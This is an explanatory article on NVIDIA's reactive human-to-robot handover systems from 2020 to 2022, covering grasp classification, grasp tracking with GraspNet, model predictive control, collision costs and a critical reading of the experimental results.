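# Chris Paxton and NVIDIA's research on reactive human-to-robot handovers

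## The handover problem and the 2020 system for blocks

In a human-to-robot handover, a person holds out an object and a robot takes it. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at NVIDIA's Seattle robotics lab built three systems that let a robot arm do this reactively, changing its plan while moving if the person moved or turned the object. The first, described in a 2020 conference paper, took small coloured blocks. The second, in a 2021 paper, took household objects it had never seen before, and the third, in a 2022 paper, added smoother motion.

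Wei Yang is first author of all three papers, and Chris Paxton, Maya Cakmak and Dieter Fox are co-authors of all three. The first, *Human Grasp Classification for Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Yang, Paxton and colleagues, 2020), marks Yang and Paxton as equal contributors. Paxton is second author of the 2021 paper. NVIDIA's project page, *Human-Robot Handovers*, marks Yang, Balakumar Sundaralingam and Paxton as equal contributors to the 2022 paper.

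Before working on handovers, Paxton studied planning for collaborative robots. Paxton's doctorate at Johns Hopkins University, finished in 2018, dealt with how to represent a task of many steps so that a robot working beside people can carry it out. As Paxton recounts in *About Me*, he joined NVIDIA as a postdoctoral researcher the same year, then worked there as a research scientist and senior research scientist until 2022. Handovers were one of several research topics in those years. NVIDIA's *Chris Paxton* page lists 23 papers, many of them about rearranging objects or following instructions in ordinary language. Paxton went on to FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, and in 2024 to Hello Robot, which makes a mobile robot called Stretch. Paxton has since moved to Agility Robotics, which in September 2026 unveiled a humanoid meant to work safely close to people, according to Claims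 Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

In 2019, before the papers were published, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a robot application called Leonardo in a keynote in Suzhou, China. During the demonstration, the robot took a block from his hand.

### Why a hand is harder than a table

A robot arm that picks a block off a table often uses a depth camera, which measures the distance to the surfaces in view. Software turns those distances into a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the visible surfaces. It then chooses a grasp, which is a pose (position and orientation) of the gripper from which closing the fingers should hold the object. Because the motors turn joints, the software must also calculate the joint angles that would put the gripper in that pose, a step called inverse kinematics. Some poses have no solution because the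 arm cannot reach them. The arm commonly moves first to a standoff pose, a short distance back from the grasp, and then to the grasp itself.

When the block is on a table, all of this can run open-loop. The robot measures once, plans once and carries out the motion without correction, because the block stays still. People drift, tilt the object or change their grip, so a handover needs closed-loop motion, in which new sensor readings correct the movement as it happens, or at least a way to detect that the plan is out of date. Fingers also cover part of the object, which leaves gaps in the point cloud, and the approaching gripper covers more. Some approaches that would be harmless on a table would make the gripper close on the person's fingers, so the robot has to avoid them. It also has to follow a path that the person will hold still for.

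Most earlier research avoided these difficulties by studying robot-to-human handovers instead. Yang and colleagues observed that when robots did receive objects, researchers often assumed the person could place the object in the gripper. That assumption fails for people who cannot look away from their task, such as surgeons, and for people whose impairments limit arm movement, so the robot has to move to their hand.

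### Sorting hands into seven categories

Yang and colleagues found the available methods for estimating exactly where the hand and object are inadequate, so they chose the easier task of identifying which of a few typical grips a person was using. Most depth-based hand trackers were trained on bare hands and tended to fail when an object was close by. Methods that estimated hand and object together were trained either on synthetic data or on data from close-range sensors, which is little use to a robot watching a person across a table.

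The system sorts hand poses into seven categories. Five describe ways of holding a block: on the open palm, in a pinch from the top, bottom or side, and in a hold the paper calls "lifting". The other two are for empty hands, one for a hand waiting to receive something and one for everything else.

To train a neural network on these categories, the researchers showed eight people an example image of each hand pose and recorded them for 20 to 60 seconds as they imitated it with each hand, moving around to vary the camera's view. The researchers gave every frame in a recording the same label, which produced 151,551 labeled images without labeling each one individually. The images have limited variety because they come from only 112 recordings, if each person recorded every category with both hands.

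Microsoft's body-tracking software for the Azure Kinect depth camera locates the hand, and the system crops the point cloud around it. A network based on PointNet++, an architecture that works directly on sets of 3D points, then assigns the cropped points to one of the seven categories. The researchers also tested how well the classifier could tell whether a hand was holding anything, and compared it with PoseCNN, a leading object detector of the time. For blocks pinched from the side, the classifier detected the object in 87.5% of cases and PoseCNN in 6.8%. For the lifting grip, the classifier detected it in 94.4% and PoseCNN in 11.9%. When fingers cover the block, little of it is visible to an object detector, but the classifier can still use the shape of the hand around it.

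Each of the five grips has a fixed approach direction, which the researchers chose manually to keep the gripper away from the person's fingers and reduce the person's effort. The planner generates ten candidate grasps around that direction by combining five tilts, from -45 to 45 degrees, with the gripper either way up. It discards any candidate whose grasp or standoff pose is out of the arm's reach or would cause a collision, and any that would block the camera's view of the object. It then sorts the rest by how far the joints would have to move and looks for a path to the standoff pose with RRT-Connect, a standard algorithm that grows branching sets of random motions from the start and the goal until they meet.

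### The task model

Besides choosing where to grasp, the robot must decide when to move, when to wait and when to give up. The 2020 system made these decisions with a task model that built on earlier work led by Paxton. In *Representing Robot Task Plans as Robust Logical-Dynamical Systems*, Paxton, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) proposed writing a task as a list of operators. Each operator combines an action with three sets of logical conditions: those that must hold before the action starts, those that must hold while it continues, and those it should bring about. The list is ordered by priority, with steps nearer the goal ranked above earlier ones and evasive reactions ranked above everything else. Many times a second, the program checks the current state of the world against the list and runs the highest-ranked operator whose conditions hold.

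The robot can then recover from mishaps without separate recovery code. In the 2019 paper's example, a robot puts a can in a kitchen drawer. If someone slams the drawer shut, the condition "drawer is open" becomes false, so the later steps can no longer run and the robot returns to opening the drawer. If the person puts the can away instead, the robot's task is finished. A conventional state machine would need a hand-written transition from nearly every step to every other.

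Paxton and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, partly closing the drawer five seconds after the robot had first opened it. A robot that followed its steps in fixed order failed every trial. The reactive list succeeded in every trial, as did a robot that computed a new plan whenever the old one failed. The replanning robot took 84 seconds on average and the reactive list took 78, a small difference given how much the times varied. The main reason to prefer the reactive list is therefore that the researchers expected constant replanning to become too slow on more complex jobs. In a test with a real arm, a person shoved the drawer, the can and the robot's hand, and the robot backtracked and retried until it finished.

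The paper also proved an upper bound on the expected number of transitions needed to finish a job. If each of the job's *N* steps leads correctly to the next with probability at least *p*, the bound is *N*/*p*<sup>*N*</sup>, even if every failure sends the robot back to the beginning. For five steps at 90%, the bound is about 8.5. The proof requires *p* to stay above zero, so it gives no guarantee when the partner never holds still.

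For handovers, Yang and colleagues wrote a list that the program checks ten times a second. The arm waits at a home position until a hand is over the table, holds a block and is stable, meaning the camera has tracked it for at least half a second and it has moved less than a set threshold between checks. The arm then chooses a grasp, plans a path and follows it. If either hand comes within 20 cm of the gripper, the arm retreats to the home position, unless it is already inside the approach region, a cone between the standoff pose and the grasp. If the block moves too far from where the camera first saw it, the arm stops and the search for a grasp begins again. If the fingers close all the way, the gripper must be empty, so the program cancels its record of holding a block and returns to an earlier step. After a successful grasp, the arm carries the block to a fixed position and puts it down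 on the table.

The 2019 kitchen robot had steered continuously using local motion rules. For handovers, the group switched to planning whole trajectories, both for safety and because the robot had to choose among many possible grasps. This made the robot somewhat less responsive, since the arm stops and plans again when the person's hand moves instead of adjusting its path along the way. The arm makes the final move from the standoff pose open-loop and without interruption, because the gripper may hide the block from the camera at that point. The robot therefore does not react to the person during this move, when it is closest to their fingers.

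### Tests with blocks

The systematic test used two Franka Panda arms at identical tables, and a person handed over four coloured blocks one at a time. The researchers compared the grasp classifier with two alternatives that ran the same task model. One was a simple baseline that always approached from the same orientation. The other used the hand pose from Microsoft's body tracker to infer the approach direction.

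| Method | Approaches completed | Grasp success | Time for one successful run | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed orientation | 42.1% | 66.7% | 11.4 s | 21.6 s |
| Hand pose from body tracker | 29.6% | 80.0% | 15.1 s | 36.5 s |
| Grasp classification | 64.3% | 100% | 13.2 s | 18.3 s |

The first column counts how often the arm reached its standoff pose without stopping to replan, and it explains much of the last column. The fixed-orientation robot was quickest once an approach worked, since it never tried an unusual grasp, but it lost that time in failed attempts. The body tracker did worst on this measure, which supports the group's decision to classify grips rather than estimate exact hand poses. The perfect grasp score deserves more caution because the paper doesn't report the number of trials, and the person used the same five grips on which the network had trained.

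Nine people aged 20 to 36, all new to the system, gave it a harder test. In the first round, they handed over four blocks however they liked, knowing only that the robot would not take a block from a moving hand. Before the second round, the researchers demonstrated the five grips and encouraged them to try each one. In the third, they handed over blocks while watching a music video and counting the faces in it.

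The robot succeeded in 73.6% of its grasp attempts overall and completed only about a third of its approaches without replanning. Grasp success was 67.3% in the first round, 90.0% in the second and 67.9% in the third. Yang and colleagues attributed the drop in the third round to distraction, but success was no higher in the first round, when participants were paying full attention. The second round differed in that participants had just seen the grips the robot could recognise. In the first round, 77% of their grips already fell within the five categories, and the others tended to make the classification uncertain, which sometimes caused the arm to back off and plan again. Because everyone went through the rounds in the same order, the study cannot separate the effect of instruction from that of practice.

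Participants' questionnaire answers varied, but they generally agreed that they and the robot had worked fluently as a team and that they trusted it. They had used only this system, so their ratings do not show whether they would have preferred it to either baseline. The researchers also took the face counts as a sign of confidence in the robot, since the average was 12.88 and the right answer was 13. But the standard deviation was 3.48, so individual counts were often far from 13 and the errors happened to cancel out in the average.

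In the distracted round, several people said that the gripper had pinched their fingers. One participant switched to an upturned palm as the safest option, and another "had to look at the robot every 10s or so", which defeats much of the purpose of a robot that takes things from busy people. The paper attributes these problems to many of the required poses being at the edge of the arm's reach and to distracted people moving their hands unintentionally. The second problem was probably made worse by the uncorrected final move, because the gripper could not respond if the hand shifted during it. Other participants mentioned detours in the arm's path, and one said that the robot might need the person to help by moving the block slightly towards the planned grasp position, so some of the successful grasps were partly due to the person.

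NVIDIA described the system as a proof of concept, with possible uses in warehouses and kitchens. Yang and colleagues said its main limitation was its single fixed set of grasp types, with approach directions that people had specified by hand. Such rules can work for small, similarly shaped blocks, but they don't cover where to grasp a mug or a pair of scissors. For those, a robot has to work out its grasps from the object itself, as the group's next system did.

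## The 2021 system for arbitrary objects

The group's second system takes objects it has no model of, such as a mug, a hand towel or a pair of scissors. The group described it in *Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (Yang, Paxton and colleagues, 2020) and presented the paper in 2021 at ICRA, a large robotics conference, where it won an award.

Few researchers had tried handovers with more than a handful of objects. Yang and colleagues noted that of 38 papers with real handovers in a survey of the field, 26 used a single object and only one used more than six. That one was *Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (Rosenberger, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020), in which a robot took 13 food items from people's hands. Rosenberger and colleagues named two weaknesses in their system, both of which the NVIDIA system addressed. The robot relied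 on an object detector trained on 80 categories to notice that a person was offering something, and the detector sometimes missed the object. The robot also kept its chosen grasp to the end, even if the object moved.

### Finding the object by finding the hand

A depth camera beside the robot records colour and distance, and Microsoft's software tracks the person's body 15 times a second. The system keeps only the points within a set distance of the tracked hand, which leaves little besides the hand and the object. It then has to separate the hand from the object.

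A network marks the hand in the colour image, and the system projects each 3D point into that image. Points that land on hand pixels count as hand and all others count as object, so the system doesn't need to recognise the object. Yang and colleagues chose this over training a network to outline the object because general-purpose methods learn mostly from things like people and buildings, and give inaccurate outlines of an unfamiliar object in someone's hand. Those errors would carry over into the grasps and make the motion unsafe. Outlining a hand is a better-defined task because the target is always the same kind of thing.

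Labelling thousands of training images manually would have been expensive, so the researchers generated the labels automatically. They recorded bare hands, kept the points near the tracked hand and projected them back into the colour image. Because the hand was empty, all of those points belonged to it, and the projection gave its outline. A standard image operation then filled in the holes. The same method can produce new training data when the robot moves to a new room.

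The outlines were rough, though. On validation images made in the same way, the network classified 99.7% of pixels correctly, but a hand fills so little of the picture that a network could score almost as well by marking nothing. Intersection over union, a stricter measure, divides the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines by the total area they cover. Averaged over hand and background, it was 68.0%. The background must have scored close to 100%, which implies about 36% for the hand. Errors in the reference outlines may explain part of the low hand score. Rosenberger and colleagues trained a hand network on 4,400 frames from an existing dataset and reached 89.7%, but on first-person video, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

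### Keeping the grasps steady

The system passes the object's points to 6-DOF GraspNet, a neural network that proposes grasps for unknown objects. The name refers to the six degrees of freedom of a gripper's pose, three for position and three for orientation. Mousavian, Eppner and Fox designed the network for objects on a table (*6-DOF GraspNet*, 2019), and Arsalan Mousavian and Dieter Fox also co-wrote the handover paper.

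GraspNet has two parts, a sampler and an evaluator. The sampler turns the object's point cloud and a pair of random numbers into a candidate grasp, so different numbers can give grasps on the rim, handle or base of a mug. The evaluator takes the same point cloud, adds points that trace the gripper in the proposed pose, and estimates the probability that the grasp will hold. Both were trained entirely in simulation, where a virtual gripper tried about seven million grasps on 206 objects and shook each object to test the grasp. Mousavian and colleagues recorded an 88% success rate on a real arm over 51 trials with 17 objects.

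If the program generated a fresh set of grasps at every moment of a handover, the best one could jump from one side of the object to the other and the arm would swerve after it. Yang and colleagues therefore carried the old grasps forward. The program shifts each grasp from the last set by a small amount, and the evaluator scores both the old pose and the shifted one. The program accepts the shifted grasp with probability

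min(new score / old score, 1).

The system always accepts a shifted grasp that scores higher. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it accepts the shifted grasp with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule from statistics. It concentrates the grasps where scores are high, and occasionally accepting a worse one keeps them from all getting stuck at the nearest peak.

After this step the program removes every grasp in which the gripper would hit the hand's points. When the hand moves quickly, most of the shifted grasps end up too far from the object or in collision with it, so the set shrinks. Once it reaches a fixed minimum, the program gets new grasps from the sampler. The rule compares each grasp only with its predecessor. A grasp whose score slips from 0.20 to 0.19 passes 95% of the time, so poor grasps can survive and a later step has to remove them.

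The original GraspNet improved its grasps differently, by calculating the direction in which the evaluator's score rose fastest and moving each grasp that way, at most 1 cm at a time. Each step took 0.3 seconds for a batch of 200 on 2019 hardware, whereas the handover system refreshed its grasps five times a second. Sundermeyer, Mousavian and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Contact-GraspNet* that existing methods were often too slow for closed-loop grasping.

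### Choosing one grasp

The gripper has two matching fingers, so it can also take any grasp after half a turn about its own axis. The program adds these turned copies to the set and calculates a standoff pose 10 cm back from each grasp. It then ranks the standoff poses by a cost:

C = 1 × min(*s* − *s*<sub>min</sub>, 0) + 5 × d(*x*, *x*<sub>prev</sub>) + 5 × d(*x*, *x*<sub>home</sub>)

Here *s* is the evaluator's score, *s*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest acceptable score, *x* is the standoff pose, *x*<sub>prev</sub> is the previous choice and *x*<sub>home</sub> is the gripper's pose when the arm is at rest. The distance *d* between two poses is the squared distance between their positions, plus a term for orientation that runs from 0 when the orientations match to 0.1 when they differ by half a turn. With positions in metres, a quarter turn of the gripper adds as much to *d* as a move of 17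 cm.

Suppose two grasps have adequate scores and their orientations match the previous choice and the home pose, so only position counts. Grasp A is 5 cm from the previous choice and 40 cm from home. Grasp B is 20 cm from the previous choice and 38 cm from home.

- A: 5 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.40² = 0.0125 + 0.8 = 0.8125
- B: 5 × 0.20² + 5 × 0.38² = 0.2 + 0.722 = 0.922

The robot chooses the option with the lower cost, so it keeps A even though B is slightly nearer home. It would switch only if B were less than 35 cm from home. Because the formula squares the distances, small departures from the previous choice add almost nothing to the cost, while large ones add a lot. The target can therefore follow a drifting hand but seldom jumps across the object.

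The quality term appears to have the wrong sign. It is zero for a grasp that meets the threshold and negative for one that falls short, so as printed it lowers the cost of a poor grasp. If B scored 0.2 below the threshold, its cost would drop to 0.722 and the robot would switch to B because of its lower quality. Treating C as a reward to be maximised doesn't fix the formula, since the robot would then favour grasps far from its last choice. *Model Predictive Control for Fluid Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Yang, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) reprinted the term unchanged. The error is probably in the notation, not the program, because a robot that preferred poor grasps would be unlikely to do as well as this one did in tests.

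### Moving towards a moving target

The arm may be unable to reach even a highly ranked grasp, so the program works down the list, runs inverse kinematics for each pose and skips a grasp if it finds no solution within a time limit. It then checks for a straight path to the standoff pose and another from there to the grasp, and takes the first candidate that passes. If none of the candidates it tries passes, the arm follows the object from a short distance until the program finds a usable grasp.

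To move the arm, the group used a method from *Riemannian Motion Policies* (Ratliff, Issac and colleagues, 2018), which builds motion out of many simple rules. Each rule takes the current position and velocity and gives a desired acceleration. One might pull the gripper towards its target while another pushes the elbow away from the table. Each rule also has a matrix that sets how much it matters in each direction, and the arm follows the weighted average:

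*a* = (*A*<sub>1</sub> + *A*<sub>2</sub> + …)<sup>−1</sup> (*A*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *A*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + …)

where *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the accelerations that the rules ask for, and *A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub> and so on are their matrices. Suppose the target rule asks for 1 m/s² down towards the table with a weight of 1, and the table rule asks for 1 m/s² upwards with a weight of 3. The average is (3 − 1)/4, so the arm accelerates upwards at 0.5 m/s². Sideways the table rule has no weight, and the target rule alone determines the motion. The arm slides along above the table instead of stopping. The weights change smoothly as the arm moves, which avoids sudden switches between rules.

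The 2021 system always calculates the arm's motion from its current state, so it can adjust a movement in progress when the target changes, whereas the 2020 system had to stop and plan again. The 2021 system updates the standoff pose about ten times a second but receives new grasps only half as often, so some updates reuse the same set.

The task model, adapted from the 2020 system, still ends with an open-loop move. When the gripper reaches the standoff pose, the updates stop, the arm drives forward and the fingers close. The program places the end point 5 cm beyond the predicted grasp so that the gripper pushes slightly into the object, which makes the open-loop move about 15 cm long. In 2022 Yang and colleagues explained that they left this move uncorrected because body tracking, segmentation and grasp estimates become less reliable as the gripper gets close.

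### Tests with three objects

In the first test, one person handed over a plastic banana, a toy mayonnaise bottle and a toy cereal box, holding each at three angles. In another test, the person turned the object after the robot's arm started to move. Yang and colleagues repeated each combination until the robot succeeded three times, and reported the success rate per attempt and the average time to a successful handover.

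| Presentation | Banana | Bottle | Cereal box | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100%, 11.9 s | 100%, 8.5 s | 75%, 10.4 s | 90%, 10.3 s |
| At 45 degrees | 100%, 7.8 s | 75%, 11.0 s | 75%, 11.0 s | 82%, 10.1 s |
| At 90 degrees | 100%, 7.9 s | 100%, 18.6 s | 100%, 15.9 s | 100%, 14.1 s |
| Turned by up to 45 degrees during the approach | 100%, 16.3 s | 100%, 10.9 s | 100%, 8.2 s | 100%, 11.8 s |
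| Turned by up to 90 degrees during the approach | 100%, 16.5 s | 75%, 18.4 s | 50%, 12.9 s | 69%, 15.4 s |

Over the first three rows, the robot succeeded in 90% of attempts and took 11.4 seconds on average. Although the cereal box was the easiest object to see, it was the hardest to take because the gripper could fit around it from only a few directions. When its broad face pointed at the camera, GraspNet sometimes found too few grasps. Stray points around the bottle's edges led the gripper to close on air beside it.

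The percentages come from few trials. Because testing stopped after three successes, 90% represents 27 successes in 30 attempts and 69% represents nine in 13. The rule also means that every combination ends in a success, which tends to inflate the rates. The robot could clearly still recover when the object turned, since it took all three objects within three attempts each time, but large turns made it slower.

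Yang and colleagues said that most of the earlier system's failures came from people moving the object after the robot had set off, and they presented the turning test as an answer to this problem. The figures that Rosenberger and colleagues published show more varied causes. Grasps failed in 10.8% of their 520 handovers, partly because the chosen spot was too wide for the gripper and partly because the hand moved too close to it. An observer stopped the robot for safety in another 5.8%, most often because the person had moved the object. Updating the grasp during the handover would help in many of these cases, but not when the chosen spot was unsuitable from the start.

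### Tests with household objects

To test a wider range of objects, Yang and colleagues gathered 26 from *A List of Household Objects for Robotic Retrieval* (Choi, Deyle and Kemp, 2009). Choi and colleagues had asked 15 people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles, how important it was for a robot to retrieve various things they had dropped or could not reach. Of 43 kinds of object, the television remote ranked first and the cigarette lighter last. The 26 objects range from pens to pillows, a far broader test than coloured blocks, and include some that ranked low, such as scissors, a newspaper and a watch. But the ratings concern objects that a robot should bring to a person, so they don't show which ones people most need a robot to take away.

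Six people each handed over ten of the objects in a fixed order, knowing that the robot would start its approach once the object was still. The robot eventually took every object from every person, and the researchers reported no contact with anyone's hand. The average approach took 10.7 seconds, and the average success rate per attempt was 81.8%.

That average gives each object equal weight, even though some needed many more attempts than others. The per-object rates imply 60 successes in 78 attempts, or 77%. The pen (50% success), mug (54.5%) and spoon (66.7%) accounted for 14 of the 18 failures, while the robot took the newspaper, plate, remote and towel on the first try every time. Yang and colleagues attributed the failures to noisy and incomplete point clouds, especially for small objects, and to the complicated shapes of some of the others.

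The mug result is notable because GraspNet had trained on mugs and, in the 2019 tests, had picked them up from a table in 13 of 15 trials. The camera in those tests was on the gripper and had a clear view, while the handover camera was beside the robot and fingers covered part of the mug. The mugs also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the handover itself caused much of the difficulty.

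The researchers traced failures to three causes. Dark surfaces absorbed the camera's light and left no depth reading. The segmentation network sometimes marked the object as part of the hand. The system could also include nearby items, such as objects in a bin, in the cropped point cloud and treat them as part of the object. Only the third cause led the gripper to close in the wrong place. In the first two cases the robot found no grasp and made no attempt, so these failures do not lower a success rate that counts only attempts.

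This also complicates a comparison with Rosenberger and colleagues, whose robot succeeded in 81.9% of handovers, almost the same rate as NVIDIA's. They counted an undetected object as a failure. Their users were the system's four developers, who handed over each item ten times in a row and could adjust as they went. The NVIDIA robot handled a more varied set of objects, including soft ones, but the two success rates don't establish which system was more reliable.

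In a second round, participants chose any five of the remaining objects. According to the project's website (Yang, Paxton and colleagues, 2021), five of the six people picked the small pillow and five picked the watch. Some then offered things from around the lab, including a power drill, a stapler and a pitcher. The researchers did not score this round, so the videos show that the robot could take such objects but not how often it missed.

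The pandemic kept the group from recruiting outsiders, so all six participants came from the lab. The paper's conclusion nonetheless refers to "naive users". The participants may well have been new to this system, but people who work in a robotics lab know more than most about depth cameras and grippers, and may hold an object in a way that makes it easier for the robot to see and grasp. Even ordinary users tend to help the robot. Chao, Paxton and colleagues (2022) observed in *HandoverSim*, a paper on testing handovers in simulation, that real people often adjust the object to prevent a failed grasp.

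Participants rated the system at around four out of five or higher on every question, though they were judging their colleagues' work and had no other system to compare it with. Several noticed that the arm changed its approach to suit the object, and one reported that it adapted "very fluidly" to adjustments they made while it was moving. Others found it slow to respond and wanted it to move faster. Yang and colleagues identified the repeated calculation of joint angles as one bottleneck and suggested running those calculations in parallel, but they also argued that a fairly low speed helps with safety. Chao and colleagues later pointed out that the motion rules also delayed the arm's response, because they added a layer of control to smooth its movement.

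## The 2022 system with model predictive control

The 2021 system kept its choice of grasp steady, but the chosen grasp could still be hard for the arm to reach, and the arm's motion could be abrupt or follow a route the person did not expect. In 2022 Yang and colleagues presented a third system, with a new method of planning the arm's motion, a learned model for choosing grasps within easy reach, and a detector for physical contact.

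Predictability matters to the person holding the object. In handover experiments at Disney Research, the forces between person and robot fell over repeated trials, and participants reported less discomfort. *Exploration of Geometry and Forces Occurring within Human-to-Robot* (2019) suggests that participants were learning to predict the robot's behavior.

### Planning by sampling

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short stretch of motion that minimises a cost, carries out its start and then plans again from the arm's new state. The 2022 system uses a stochastic version, which finds good motions by generating many random ones and comparing them. Bhardwaj, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2021), in *STORM*, had made this fast enough for a robot arm by running the calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. Balakumar Sundaralingam then worked on the handover system. Each round has four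 steps:

1. The program draws a large batch of candidate motions, each a series of accelerations for the arm's joints, from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the current plan. Some of STORM's tests used 500 candidates.
2. It calculates where each candidate would take the arm over the next two seconds and adds up the costs along the way.
3. It moves the centre of the distribution towards the cheap candidates.
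4. It sends the start of the revised plan to the arm and keeps the rest as the starting point for the next round.

In the third step, each candidate gets a weight of e<sup>−cost/β</sup>, where β sets how strongly the weighting favours the lowest-cost motions. Suppose β is 1 and three candidates have costs of 2, 3 and 5. Their shares of the total weight are about 71%, 26% and 4%. If they accelerate a joint at 1.0, 0.4 and −1.0 rad/s², the weighted average is about 0.77 rad/s², close to the lowest-cost candidate's value. The program moves its plan only part of the way towards that average so that one unusual batch doesn't change the motion too much.

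The handover system's controller revises the arm's motion 50 to 100 times a second, but new grasps arrive only five times a second. This means 10 to 20 revisions for each new set of grasps. The arm's target is only as recent as the last grasp update, and a hand moving at 20 cm a second travels 4 cm between updates.

The group had tried MPC on handovers before. In *Collaborative Interaction Models for Optimized Human-Robot Teamwork*, Fishman, Paxton and colleagues (2019) planned the robot's motion and predicted the person's in a single calculation, so that the two would meet at a sensible place. Their program improved the motions by following the slope of the cost function, which therefore had to be smooth. Bhardwaj and colleagues reported that each update took 140 milliseconds, which is about seven updates a second. Sampling-based MPC doesn't need a slope, so it can also handle a yes-or-no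 cost, such as whether the arm hits something.

However, sampling had a reputation for jerky motion, which would be a serious fault in a handover. To avoid this, STORM spread its samples evenly over the possible accelerations, since ordinary random numbers cluster and leave gaps, and fitted smooth curves through them so that the acceleration would not jump from one moment to the next. In simulation, the motion had low jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) even with 200 candidates. STORM was less precise than conventional planners, with a median position error of 4.8 mm against 0.5 mm or less, but that probably matters little when the camera's view of the object is noisy.

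Looking two seconds ahead also helps the arm get around obstacles. The STORM project's page of *further experimental results* compares STORM with the 2021 system's motion rules, which did not look ahead, in a simulated cabinet. An arm following the rules got stuck when its goal was on the other side of a cabinet wall, while STORM found a way around. But STORM also got stuck behind a large wall when the researchers shortened its look-ahead from 30 steps to 15. They called this "a fundamental limitation" of the approach.

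### The costs

The main cost draws the gripper towards its standoff pose, which is 15 cm back from the grasp in this system. Another encourages it to get there in a straight line:

cost = 30 × (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the gripper's direction of motion and the direct line to its target. The cost is zero when the gripper is on course, about 0.5 at 10 degrees off course, 15 at 60 degrees, and 60 when the gripper moves directly away. The controller can therefore make small corrections with little penalty, but it takes a wide detour only to avoid a larger cost.

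The larger cost term is for collisions. The system represents the person's hand as a sphere and penalises any motion that would take the arm into it. It also places a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, between the camera and the hand. If the arm stays out of the capsule, it cannot block the camera's view of the hand, so tracking can continue during the approach.

These shapes are crude but quick to check. A point is inside the sphere if its distance from the centre is less than the sphere's radius, and inside the capsule if its distance from the line between camera and hand is less than the capsule's radius. The controller has to repeat these checks at many points along every candidate path, so a detailed model of the fingers would slow it down.

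The collision limits have a weight of 5,000, compared with 30 for straightness, so the controller will take a long detour to avoid the hand. But the limits are only penalties, so they do not guarantee that the arm will stay clear. If every candidate in a batch leads to a collision, the controller averages them anyway. Averaging can also create a new collision. If one candidate passes to the left of the hand and another to the right, a path midway between them hits the hand.

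Yang and colleagues relied on STORM's simulated tests for evidence that heavy penalties work. In one test, the arm reached for ten poses and violated its joint limits 1,624 times without a penalty. The count fell to 218 with a penalty weight of 50, to 49 with a weight of 100 and to zero with a weight of 500 or more. Another test used five poses that the arm could reach only by hitting itself. It spent 2,730 time steps in collision without a penalty. Every weight tested reduced this to zero, and the arm stopped short of the target instead. The results are encouraging, but a joint limit is fixed, whereas a hand can move into the arm's path after the controller has made its plan.

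Later researchers got worse results from penalties. In the simulated tests in *BC-MPPI* (2025), a controller that relied on them failed to reach its target in every scenario, and collisions increased rapidly as the scenes became more complex. That controller was the baseline for a competing method, and the result may depend on how heavily it weighted collisions. A more general objection applies regardless of the weights, because standard controllers of this type treat constraints only as costs and so cannot enforce a strict limit (*Projection-Retraction MPPI*, 2026).

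### Choosing grasps within easy reach

The 2021 system took the first grasp on its list that the arm could reach, whether easily or only barely. An arm at the edge of its reach has little freedom to follow a moving hand, keep to a straight path or steer around the fingers.

Manipulability measures this freedom. For a two-link arm that moves in a plane, it is the product of the link lengths and the sine of the elbow's bend. With 40 cm links, it is 0.16 m² when the elbow is at a right angle and 0.08 m² when bent by 30 degrees. It is zero when the arm is straight, because the hand can then swing sideways but cannot immediately move in or out. The formula is longer for a robot arm with more joints, but manipulability still falls to zero when the gripper loses a direction of movement.

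Yang and colleagues trained a model to identify which grasps would give the arm the highest manipulability. Each query takes 1.3 milliseconds, so the system could make about 150 queries between grasp updates, even running them one at a time. This speed removes much of the delay that the group had attributed to inverse kinematics in 2021.

When Bhardwaj and colleagues raised the weight on manipulability in STORM, the arm at first reached its target poses more accurately. Beyond a certain weight, its position became less accurate again because the controller sacrificed precision to keep the joints in a configuration with high manipulability. Favoring manipulability could also make a handover worse, because the easiest grasp for the arm may be poor for the object or awkward for the person.

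### Detecting contact

Because the camera is least reliable at the moment of transfer, the 2022 system also uses the forces on the arm. A small neural network uses noisy force and torque data to detect whether the gripper has touched the hand or the object, which helps the robot time the physical handover.

To collect training data, the researchers sent the gripper to random positions. As it was about to arrive, someone pushed or pulled on it and pressed a key to mark the contact. The researchers recorded joint positions, speeds and efforts, along with the forces and torques. The dataset has about 20,000 samples, of which about 8% show contact. The network classified 93.6% of the test samples correctly.

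The 93.6% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test samples showed contact. If it was also 8%, a program that always answered "no contact" would be right 92% of the time. In 1,000 such readings, 80 would show contact, and an accuracy of 93.6% would mean 64 errors. The network could miss 60 of the 80 contacts and raise four false alarms, which would make it nearly useless for timing a handover. It could also catch all 80 and raise 64 false alarms, in which case it would often react when there was no contact. The share of contacts it detects and the share of its alarms that are correct would be better measures of how well it works.

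The test readings may also differ from those in a real handover, because a deliberate push on the gripper probably gives a clearer signal than a light touch from a pen or a hand towel. The labels depend on how quickly someone pressed the key.

### Tests of speed and success

Yang and colleagues tested three versions of the system. MPC uses the new controller without the reachability model, and MPC-R adds that model. MPC-GoalSet gives the controller a set of grasps instead of a single target, so it can choose among them as it plans the motion.

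The first experiment covered handovers of three objects at the left, centre and right of the workspace, with each object held in three ways at each location, for a total of 27 combinations. The average approach took 7.1 seconds, compared with 11.5 seconds for the 2021 system, a reduction of 38%. The success rate rose from 85.7% to 88.3%, which amounts to less than one extra success per 27 handovers. The gain in speed is much larger and addresses a complaint from the 2021 participants.

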